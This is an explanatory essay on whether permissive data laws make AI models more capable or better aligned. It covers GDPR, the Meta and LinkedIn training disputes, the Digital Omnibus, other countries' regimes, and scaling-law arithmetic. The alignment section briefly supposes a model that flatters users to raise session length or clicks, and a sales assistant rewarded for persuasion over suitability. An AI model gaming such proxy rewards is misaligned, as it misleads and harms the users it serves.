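# Does permissive data access make AI models more capable or better aligned?

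## The claim and what is needed to test it

A permissive data regime is a set of laws and enforcement practices that lets developers collect data and train AI models on it with few conditions. Since about 2017, investors, politicians and analysts have argued that countries with such regimes will build better AI than countries with strict privacy laws. They usually contrast China, and sometimes the United States, with the European Union, whose General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and requires companies to have a legal ground for every use of it.

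The strongest form of the argument for permissive data access is that AI systems learn from examples, and the most valuable examples are records of what people write, buy, ask and do. People produce these records everywhere, but developers can train on them only where the law allows it. According to the argument, developers who face few legal restrictions get more records, build better products and attract more users, which gives them even more records. Developers who start under stricter rules fall behind and can't catch up.

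### From Chinese phones to European law

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist and former president of Google China, gave the argument its best-known version in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). US senators read advance copies, according to The Wire China. Lee had made the argument a year earlier in a paper with Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group. They wrote that a very good scientist with "a ton of data" would beat a "super scientist" with little, as Axios reported in *New paper* (2017). Their figures were for phone use, with Chinese users paying for goods by phone 50 times as much as Americans did and ordering food by phone ten times as much.

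According to Fortune's (2018) review, the book also argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery, which favours brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers with a great deal of data win. Lee mostly meant data about people's daily habits. *China's oceans of everyday data* (Coyne, 2020) quotes the passage, which lists users' "location every second of the day", how they commute, what they like to eat and when they buy groceries and beer. That September, Lee told the China Development Forum that if data were petroleum, China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*).

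Privacy law is only part of the reason China has so much data. China had more than 800 million internet users, and they used their phones for more of their daily lives than Americans did, which would produce a lot of data under almost any privacy law. Other writers in 2018 emphasized the law. Laboure (2018) wrote that China's legal framework let technology firms collect a wide range of user data for a wide range of purposes. In May of that year RANE, a risk-analysis firm, predicted that the growing demand for privacy would "handicap the United States" against China, though its analysts also thought that data quality mattered as much as quantity and that Chinese citizens would want more privacy in time. Lee expected China to adopt a weaker law similar to the GDPR, according to the China-Britain Business Council (CBBC).

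Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put numbers on the argument. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, scored the two countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, each as a share of the world total. China led only on data, by 20.0 to 5.5. With all four drivers weighted equally, China averaged 17 and the United States 33. How much more would data have to matter for China to draw level? Give data a weight of w and every other driver a weight of 1. China's other scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the totals match when

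20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

which makes w about 5.2. Ding put it cautiously at "over four times". The exercise is rough, as Ding admitted, and it has a limit that matters here: the stand-in for data was the number of mobile phone users. That measures how many people a country has and how many of them own phones. It would not move if China passed the strictest privacy law in the world. On the law itself Ding was doubtful for a different reason. In January 2018 the Chinese government had issued a standard on personal information that Samm Sacks, an analyst at a Washington think tank, judged more onerous than the GDPR.

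Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who teaches at Yale, observed in 2023 that Lee had left out language models. These models learn from a different kind of data, text, and Chinese censors remove text about the Cultural Revolution, Tiananmen, Tibet and much else. In *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*, he cited Freedom House's 2022 ratings, which gave China 2 points out of 35 on limits to online content, against an average of 20 in a sample of 70 countries. He conceded that nobody could measure the effect on a model with any precision. His argument also depends on Chinese developers training mainly on text from inside the national firewall, which he took for granted. A commentary in the South China Morning Post, *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, pointed to models built for industry, and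 a model that schedules factory maintenance does have little use for political history. Even if Roach is right about censorship, the effect of privacy law remains open, because a country can be lax about privacy and strict about speech.

The argument has returned in Europe, this time about web data. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025), a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a "radical simplification of GDPR". He reasoned that training takes vast amounts of public web data and that legal uncertainty over its use causes costly delays. People tend to conflate two figures from the speech. The first is that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% relative to American peers. The second is that in the previous year the United States produced 40 large foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build), China 15 and the EU 3. The first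 figure measures the cost of data, but the difference in model counts could have many causes, and Draghi also lists scarce funding, a divided market and expensive electricity among Europe's troubles.

In November 2026, sixteen European business associations warned members of the European Parliament that if the rules make data too hard to use, European companies will be unable to develop their own models and will have to rely on foreign ones. The Russian agency ПРАЙМ reported the warning in *Европа рискует проиграть гонку ИИ из-за собственных законов, пишет FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The warning concerned a pending reform that would let developers train on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, which requires no consent, as KIberblick explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The privacy campaigners at noyb had already objected. They wrote in *AI* (2026) that most EU companies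 have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American corporations, so looser rules would chiefly help the Americans. This objection is about who would benefit and does not dispute the value of data. The GDPR protects people in the EU whichever company holds their data, so loosening it would free Google as well as a start-up in Lyon.

### How developers build a model

Grocery receipts and web pages enter a model at different points and do different things there.

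Pretraining comes first. The developer assembles a very large body of text and cuts it into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program checks which token actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that this token becomes more probable next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The measure of progress is the loss, the average prediction error:

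L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens and p the probability that the model gave to the right one. A probability of one half costs 0.69 at that position; one quarter costs 1.39. Lower is better. The formula contains no term for truth or decency, and a model lowers its loss by predicting a forged invoice just as it does by predicting an honest one.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add post-training. They first train the model to imitate examples of good answers, using the same prediction method as in pretraining. Then they commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer people prefer.

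That second model can supply a reward. The main model produces an answer, the second model scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. Scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from users, through a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or a longer session. Most of these are proxy rewards, which are measurable signals that developers use in place of what they actually want. Text to imitate shows a model what people produce, but a reward determines what the model gets better at achieving, so a bad reward can do damage that a bad paragraph in the pretraining text may not.

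Legal texts rarely make these distinctions. *EU simplification agenda*, published by wired-gov, quotes a recital in the European Commission's reform proposal that refers only to personal data in "the training, testing and validation phase". The table separates the main kinds of data by where they usually enter and by the rules that most often limit them.

| Kind of data | Where it usually enters | Rules that most often limit it |
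|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Pretraining | Copyright; privacy law where a page concerns identifiable people; the site's terms |
| Licensed works, such as books and news archives | Pretraining, sometimes post-training examples | Copyright and contract |
| User conversations | Post-training examples and ratings | Privacy law; the company's terms of service |
| Behavioural data: clicks, edits, keystrokes, movements on camera | Reward; the main diet of recommendation systems | Privacy law; terms of service |
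| State records, such as police video and health files | Specialised models | State data-sharing rules; privacy law |

Copyright may still bar developers from a newspaper's archive in a country with no privacy law. State access to data can also expand while privacy law becomes stricter for firms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes China's 2017 cybersecurity law as dramatically increasing firms' data protection duties while also making it easier for officials to get at the firms' data. Anyone who classes China as permissive therefore has to specify whether they mean for firms or for the state. The Chinese facial recognition firms in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* presumably got their video through police contracts, a form of state data-sharing that gives no company a general right to collect data.

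### Capability and alignment

"Better AI" can mean more capable AI or better aligned AI. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, as measured by tests or real use. Alignment is how far its behaviour matches what its users and society have good reason to want, including honesty and avoiding harm. People sometimes want things without good reason, such as flattery or help forging a prescription, and providing them does not make a model better aligned.

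If a bank trains its assistant on a million more recorded sales calls, the assistant will probably get better at persuading customers to sign, which is a gain in capability. Whether it tells a retired customer that the product is wrong for her depends largely on what the bank rewarded, and the extra calls could make it more or less likely to do so. Alignment can also improve without a gain in capability. Teaching a model to admit when it does not know an answer can make it more honest while lowering its score on a test that gives credit for lucky guesses.

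Capability and alignment are still connected, because a model that misunderstands a request cannot do what the person wanted. More data could therefore improve alignment by making models more capable, but a study that reports higher test scores does not show whether alignment improved.

### The argument in steps

The claim about capability breaks into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Permissive law gives developers more usable data.
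2. That data raises capability.
3. Rivals under stricter law cannot replace it.
4. So permissive countries lead.

The conclusion does not quite follow without two further premises. Data must matter enough to outweigh differences in chips, researchers and money, which Ding meant to probe with the weight w. The benefit must also go to domestic developers, which noyb denies. Even accepting all the premises does not settle policy. CSET's analysts hold that nobody can win the competition in AI without large datasets, yet they recommend stronger privacy protection for Americans, partly to keep China from getting American data.

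Premise 1 is about usable data. Good evidence for it would show that firms under a strict law hold or train on less data than similar firms elsewhere, and that the gap appeared when the law took effect. Economists test for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a law affects with the change in a group it does not. The premise would be weaker if developers under strict law trained on much the same web pages anyway, or if only the companies that gathered the extra data in permissive countries could use it. Draghi's 20% is relevant to this premise, but it measures a cost to firms in general rather than the number of training tokens.

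Premise 2 allows a cleaner test. Researchers can train two models of the same size in the same way, leave the restricted data out of one, and measure the difference in their scores, called the data compliance gap. A wide gap across many tasks would support the premise, while a gap close to zero, or one confined to a few subjects, would weaken it. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and amount of training data, help estimate how much extra tokens should reduce loss. The data in the experiment has to match the data in the argument. Results on faces in police video cannot establish what web text does for a language model, and Lee's shopping trails are different from both.

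Such a gap shows only what a developer loses by dropping data and doing nothing else. Testing premise 3 requires a harder comparison, in which the restricted developer may use every lawful substitute: better curation (selecting, filtering and weighting the remaining data), synthetic text written by a model, paid licences, and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). If the gap remains, that supports the premise. If it closes, the cost of closing it still matters, because a substitute that only the richest companies can afford would leave smaller ones behind.

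Only evidence from countries' experience can test the conclusion directly, and there is little of it. China, the United States and the EU differ in chips, capital, energy prices and the size of their home markets as well as in law, so a ranking of the three would fit almost any theory. Results before and after a change in the law would be better evidence, as would comparisons of countries with similar wealth and computing power but different limits on how developers may use data. "Lead" also needs to be defined in advance, because a country might excel at shopping apps and have no frontier language model.

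The claim about alignment is separate and has two forms. The hopeful form is that more data about people teaches a model what they want, because a developer who can see what users correct, abandon or come back to learns things that no questionnaire would reveal. Evidence for this would be that models trained on richer records of people's behaviour then act in ways those same people endorse when they have time to think. Longer sessions or more clicks would not be enough, because a model can increase both by flattering people.

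The worried version of the claim is that data taken by surveillance teaches models the wrong aims. This version needs a mechanism, because the words or pixels a model is trained on normally carry no sign of whether anyone consented. One candidate is selection, since surveillance records some people and some acts far more than others. Another is the collector's purpose, which can enter through the labels. CSET describes systems in Xinjiang that use up to 60 data points, including whether a person has grown a beard or quit smoking, to decide who needs "reeducation". Officials had decided what counted as suspicious before any training began. To test whether provenance itself matters, researchers would have to hold the content of the data constant and vary its source, then do the same with the labels and the reward, and check each time whether the model's behavior changed.

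## Whether permissive law gives developers more data

A country's data law consists of several laws, and a developer may need permission under each. Suppose a woman in Cologne posts a photograph of her choir on Facebook with the song's lyrics, and Meta, which owns Facebook, wants to train a model on the post. Meta needs a legal basis under privacy law to process the singers' names and faces, and another under copyright law to copy the lyrics, whose author has never dealt with Meta. It must also keep to the terms it agreed with the woman and to any legal limits on those terms. If a city camera had filmed the choir instead, a developer would have had to get the film from the city under the rules on data held by the state.

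### Four permissions

These permissions vary independently, even within one country. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a privacy challenge to Meta's training on public posts. Six months later the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case brought by GEMA, a German music collecting society. The court found that ChatGPT's model stores reproductions of protected song lyrics, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*. An appeal is pending. A week before the Munich ruling, London's High Court had gone the other way, holding that an image model that stores no copies is not itself an infringing copy. Getty Images, the claimant, had by then dropped its complaint about the training itself for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

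Japan has one of the world's most permissive copyright rules. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has let anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis, so long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner. But in June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent. Britain's privacy law closely resembles the GDPR, while its copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. EU law lets companies mine any work they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, so its copyright rules are more permissive than Britain's for commercial developers. In Germany, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed the photographer Robert Kneschke's appeal against LAION, a non-profit that assembles image datasets, in December 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge reports.

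| | Personal data | Protected works | Data held by the state | Customers' data under company terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Needs a legal ground; legitimate interest can serve | Companies may mine unless the owner opts out | Permit system for health data, not yet in operation | Terms cannot override privacy law; users can object |
| United States | No general federal statute; about twenty state laws | Fair use, case by case | Federal agencies are pooling records | Terms largely decide; regulators pursue deception |
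| China | Consent or another listed ground; no legitimate interest | No exception written for data mining | Agencies share widely; official data markets | Users must be able to switch training off |
| Japan | Consent for sensitive data and for most transfers to others | Broad exception for data analysis | Medical data through certified intermediaries | Company must keep to the purpose it stated |
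| United Kingdom | Close to the GDPR | Exception for non-commercial research only | Health records inside secure research environments | Much as in the EU |

No country in the table is permissive or strict in every column, so any ranking from lax to strict depends on which column is used.

### What European law asks of a developer

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six grounds: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, 2026). A developer who scrapes a billion pages cannot ask everyone named on them for consent, and most of the other grounds do not fit, which leaves legitimate interests. The national regulators had no common position on that ground until the end of 2024.

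The European Data Protection Board, which brings those regulators together, then set out a three-step test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, precise and real, such as building a chatbot to assist users. It must then show that it needs the personal data because no less intrusive method would serve that interest. Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. Much of this last step depends on what those people could reasonably expect, including whether they posted in public, what privacy settings the site offered and whether they know that the data is online. A developer who would otherwise fail can add safeguards, but these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

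The board also said that a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's personal data out of it, by deliberate extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful, although regulators can still act against the training. If personal data stays in the model, any other company that deploys it must make an appropriate check on whether the developer broke the law.

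Sensitive data is harder to use lawfully. The GDPR forbids processing data on health, religion, political opinions and similar subjects unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies, and a general web crawl inevitably collects a lot of this data.

### Meta's eleven-month pause

Meta was the first large test of these rules. In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train a language model on what adults across Europe had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). In June, Meta told users that training would start on the 26th. The commission and consumer groups objected. On 14 June the commission welcomed Meta's decision to pause, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*.

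In September the Irish commission asked the European board for the opinion described above, which it received in December. At the commission's urging, Meta gave users longer notice and clearer explanations, made the objection form work inside its apps, and added filters and de-identification, which removes details that identify a particular person. In April 2025 Meta announced a new start date of 27 May.

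Two German bodies tried to prevent this. According to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne court for an injunction, and Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three more months. The court refused the injunction on 23 May, Hamburg dropped its proceedings, and Meta began training on the planned date.

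In applying the three steps, the court accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate and that Meta had described a concrete one, an assistant adapted to regional customs. On necessity, the consumer organisation had proposed using anonymised data, synthetic data or only people's conversations with Meta's own AI. The judges found none of these a sufficiently reliable alternative. They added that courts should not set requirements that nobody can meet once regulators have accepted legitimate interest in principle. The finding on alternatives rested on the evidence available in urgent proceedings, where Meta had to show only that its account was more likely true than not, so it does not establish that synthetic data is inadequate.

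Meta won the balancing step, but it was closer than the outcome suggests. In Meta's favour, search engines could already find the posts, Meta was removing some identifying details, and users had about six weeks to object. Against it, the judges found that people could not have expected such use of anything they posted before 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first announced. They also acknowledged that someone who appears in a friend's post has no way to object, and that data can be removed from a finished model only to a limited extent. The judges also rejected an argument based on the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent. In their view, putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one unstructured dataset does not combine them in the legal sense, because nothing links the records of the same person.

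The law delayed Meta's use of public posts by around a year, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025), and eleven months passed between the planned and actual starting dates. Meta's notice covered everything that users had made public since opening their accounts, so when the pause ended, the old posts were still available, along with eleven months of new ones. Meta did lose the posts of people who objected or made them private, and whatever its filters removed. Any model it finished during the pause also had to be trained without the delayed data, just as if the law had prohibited its use.

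The matter is still unresolved. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig refused another injunction, this time because the Dutch foundation that requested it had waited too long. PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections* reports that the judges still found that the training includes children's data whenever adults post it.

The law restricted LinkedIn more. LinkedIn had been training on American members' data since at least September 2024, and in March 2025 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it wanted to do the same with Europeans' data from November. According to the commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn then agreed to use fewer kinds of personal data, draw on a shorter period, do more to exclude minors and filter pages that might reveal, for example, trade union membership. The commission said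 that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training and only saw no need to intervene for now. This does not give developers the certainty they may want before spending money on a training run.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed writing the practice into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covers cookies and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029. Like Draghi's 20%, that figure concerns costs, not the amount of data a developer would get. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission says the proposal would improve competitiveness without weakening protection.

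In April 2026, a compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, explicitly rejected the article on AI training. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The draft was stricter than the position of the data protection authorities, which had favoured the article in February provided that lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe. On 21 October, however, the Council adopted a position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis.

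The article would confirm legitimate interest as a ground for AI, but KIberblick points out that the balancing test would remain and that people could object to any AI processing, whatever its legal ground. A training set could contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Under another new article, pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, would no longer count as personal for a buyer who cannot work out who is behind the codes. That may affect the supply of data more than the article on AI training, because records that never appear on the web would become easier to trade. However, the Council rejected the Commission's broader plan to redefine personal data itself. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance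 on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who had warned that the plan "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

None of this is law yet. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and final negotiations with the Council and Commission can't begin until it does. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about the basic aim and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Aura Salla, a conservative, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, cannot imagine Europe becoming more competitive by undermining fundamental rights.

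The governments are split as well. Spain wants companies to keep justifying any use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia object that the GDPR should not single out one technology. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, although the campaigners at noyb had counted Germany among the supporters. Germany was hardly voting for privacy, since a few weeks earlier it had held up the Council with a proposal to exempt some companies and non-profits from the GDPR altogether.

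People disagree over how much Article 88bis would change. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that legitimate interest was already available for AI under the board's opinion, and Meta's and LinkedIn's training supports this. noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" because it reads the text as presuming that the company's interest prevails, even over people who never used its products and over posts that are decades old. If the balancing test survives as KIberblick describes it, McGrath is closer to right about public posts. But a written rule would still improve developers' chances in court, and it might have shortened Meta's eleven-month delay.

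### The United States, China, Japan and Britain

Congress has passed no general privacy statute, but about twenty states, including California, have their own. Most of these laws let people opt out of certain uses of their data, such as its sale, and do not require a legal ground for each use. They also generally exempt information that is already lawfully public, so scraped web text falls largely outside them. Some laws are stricter, such as the Illinois law that requires written consent before a company records the geometry of a face. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law.

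American companies also face fairly few legal limits on using their own customers' data. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's chats unless they switched the setting off, and this required no new legislation. The main check is the Federal Trade Commission, which warned in February 2024 that a company that quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training may be deceiving its customers.

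American developers face the greatest risk from copyright. Judges decide case by case whether copying is fair use, which requires no licence. In June 2025 one federal judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after the ruling, another judge found for Meta, mainly because the writers who sued had brought little evidence of harm to their market, but he added that such training would be unlawful in many circumstances. A third had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival research tool. "Permissive" describes this regime poorly, because a developer learns what its data will cost only after it has trained the model.

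Chinese privacy law is stricter on paper than many people who cite China as the permissive case acknowledge. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does not include legitimate interest among its grounds for processing personal information, although it lets companies make reasonable use of information people have already made public. The generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information in training data. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, including politically forbidden material. It also requires companies to give users a way to opt out of having their inputs used for training.

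China is more permissive with data the state holds. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy*, China has let agencies share data about citizens and companies since 2014. It was later the first country to set up official markets for data, and firms there can now list data as an asset on their balance sheets. Observers have found the results of sharing between agencies mixed, with side effects including corruption and distrust. The Hub mainly worries that the United States is now copying part of this approach by building a unified federal data set. But pooling records inside a government does not give them to private developers, and developers must pay for data on an exchange just as they would for a licence.

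Chinese developers do have one legal advantage at home, and it comes from strict rules. The Hinrich Foundation's *How do China’s restrictive data policies challenge US technology leadership?* explains that Chinese law makes many firms store data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Foreign companies therefore struggle to combine Chinese data with their other data, while domestic platforms can use it at scale. Because such a rule reduces one developer's data and protects another's, it doesn't fit on a simple scale from lax to strict.

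Japan is moving to match its privacy law to its copyright law. In January 2026 its privacy regulator published a plan to drop the consent requirement for sharing personal data, and for collecting sensitive data that is already public, if the data is used only to produce statistics. The regulator counts some AI development as producing statistics.

Meta also paused training on British users' data in June 2024, when Britain's privacy statute was still almost word for word the GDPR. By September it had announced that it would go ahead and offer an opt-out, and the British regulator said that it would monitor the training but had not approved it. Under nearly the same law, the pause lasted about three months in Britain and eleven in the EU. The difference came from the regulators and from the Irish regulator's need to persuade its counterparts across Europe.

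### How far a privacy law reaches

As Chambers explains, the GDPR applies to a company anywhere in the world if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A California laboratory that sells a chatbot in France is therefore still covered if it trains the model in Nevada. A laboratory that only downloads web pages and sells nothing in Europe has a better case for being outside the law, but it gives up 450 million potential customers. Foreign developers also face pressure from European business customers, because a European company that deploys a foreign model containing personal data has to look into how the developer made it.

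The supply of public text is much the same everywhere. Common Crawl, a non-profit in California, publishes copies of billions of web pages that anyone can download for free. Developers in Paris, Hangzhou and San Francisco can all start from the same files. Site owners who ask crawlers to stay away ask this of crawlers from every country. The law in a developer's home country therefore affects the legal risk of using these files far more than it affects their contents.

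The GDPR's territorial rule does put European developers at a disadvantage. A company established in the EU has to follow the GDPR for all the personal data it processes, including data about people in Brazil or Texas, while an American competitor has to follow it only for data about people in Europe. On paper, a laboratory in Paris therefore needs a legal ground for processing data about every person named in Common Crawl, while one in San Francisco needs it for only a fraction of them.

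Defenders of the claim about permissive law reasonably reply that a rule binds only those a regulator can reach. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells face searches to the police. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview answered that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. When the Italian regulator questioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, in January 2025, DeepSeek gave much the same answer, and the regulator ordered a block on its app. The block kept DeepSeek from adding Italian users but did not change the model, which was already trained.

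Enforcement does differ, and it most affects companies with offices, bank accounts and customers in Europe. These include every European start-up, as well as Meta, Google and Microsoft. Meta's presence in Europe is why it paused when the Irish regulator objected. Companies with little business in Europe gain most from weak enforcement. For large American companies, the difference mostly causes delays, including the later release of some products in Europe.

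The strength of Premise 1 therefore depends on the type of data. It is weak for public web text, which makes up most of a language model's pretraining data. It is stronger for data that people give to one company, such as posts, chats and professional profiles, where European rules delayed Meta and narrowed what LinkedIn could use. It is probably strongest for sensitive records, such as medical files, where a developer may get nothing without a permit or explicit consent. The EU is loosening its rules for health records too. Once the European Health Data Space applies, researchers and companies will be able to work with these records in secure environments under a permit for a stated purpose.

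Looser law on data that people give to one company helps the company that already holds it. The Cologne judges noted that outsiders cannot readily scrape posts from Facebook accounts, so a ruling in Meta's favour gave Meta material that a French laboratory could not have collected under any privacy law. This is the best argument for noyb's view that the Omnibus would mainly benefit American companies. The reform's supporters have a better case on web text, where every developer has the same files and small European developers can least afford a lawsuit. They wanted more than they got. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Salla wants the data to stay in Europe for European firms, but she also wants to bring it into the trade talks with Washington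 so that American companies would at least have to pay for it, which suggests she does not expect European firms to be the main users.

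## How much capability additional data buys

Permissive law gives developers more of some kinds of data. How much the extra data improves a model depends largely on how much the developer already has. Researchers have quantified this relationship for pretraining text.

### What the scaling law predicts

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the final loss of these models with one formula:

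L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since even a perfect model could not predict every next word with certainty. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The team's published estimates from its training runs are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

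Returns to data diminish because β is small. Doubling the data divides the data penalty by 2^0.28, or about 1.21, which removes about 18% of the remaining penalty, so each doubling removes less than the one before. To halve the penalty, a developer needs about 12 times as much data, and to halve it again, about 12 times as much as that. A likely reason is that ordinary grammar and well-known facts appear early in training, and most of the later data repeats them.

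At the time, the formula was an argument for using more data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. With the same computing budget, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. This is evidence for premise 2, although DeepMind got the extra text without a change in the law.

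The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their values include B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Their fit still supports the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

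For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, the data penalty with the 2022 constants is 410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.084. Losing 8% of the tokens, a loss that website opt-outs can cause, raises the penalty to 0.086, while doubling the tokens lowers it to 0.069. The table adds a developer who has only 10 billion tokens and repeats each calculation with the re-estimated constants.

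| Change in training data | Change in loss, 2022 constants | Change in loss, 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 8% of 15 trillion tokens | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Double 15 trillion tokens | −0.015 | −0.007 |
| Double 10 billion tokens | −0.115 | −0.103 |

Loss is an average of logarithms, so these figures can be converted into probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right next token a typical probability of 20%. Doubling a training set of 15 trillion tokens raises that to about 20.3%, while losing 8% of the original set lowers it to 19.96%. Doubling a training set of 10 billion tokens raises it from 20% to 22.4%.

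Extra data matters most where data is scarce. An English-language developer with trillions of tokens gains little from another few percent, but many developers have far less. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that one large web collection, after filtering, holds only about 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. A law that released a modest archive of Slovenian text could improve a Slovenian model more than a far larger release of English text would improve an English one.

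### Where the illustration breaks down

Fifteen trillion tokens is 30 times more than DeepMind's largest runs used, so the example applies the formula far beyond the evidence for it. The formula also treats the missing 8% as a random sample of the data. If the missing pages held most of the web's writing on kidney disease, the average loss would barely change, but the model might give noticeably worse answers to a dialysis patient.

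Loss also predicts skill unevenly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method that lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. With this small change in loss, the model's score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but by only 2.2 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The model improved on six of eight measures. A drop in loss of 0.015 could likewise have no visible effect on one task and matter on another.

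Xu and colleagues also found a fault in the formula. Because it adds the two penalties separately, it implies that a shortage of data hurts a large model no more than a small one. When they trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, having less data hurt the larger models more. Their largest model had about 14 parameters per token in the smallest dataset, whereas the largest Llama 3 model at launch, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter. The fault probably matters little for a model like that, but it would matter more if developers kept enlarging their models after the supply of text stopped growing.

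### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. Language model developers mostly avoided this until Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much repetition hurts performance. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and an identical model on one pass through 178 billion unique tokens. The loss of the model trained on repeated text was only 0.5% higher.

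They summarized the results by asking how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens in the dataset, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much text, which is almost as good as having four times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth only about 10.5 times as much text, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times as much.

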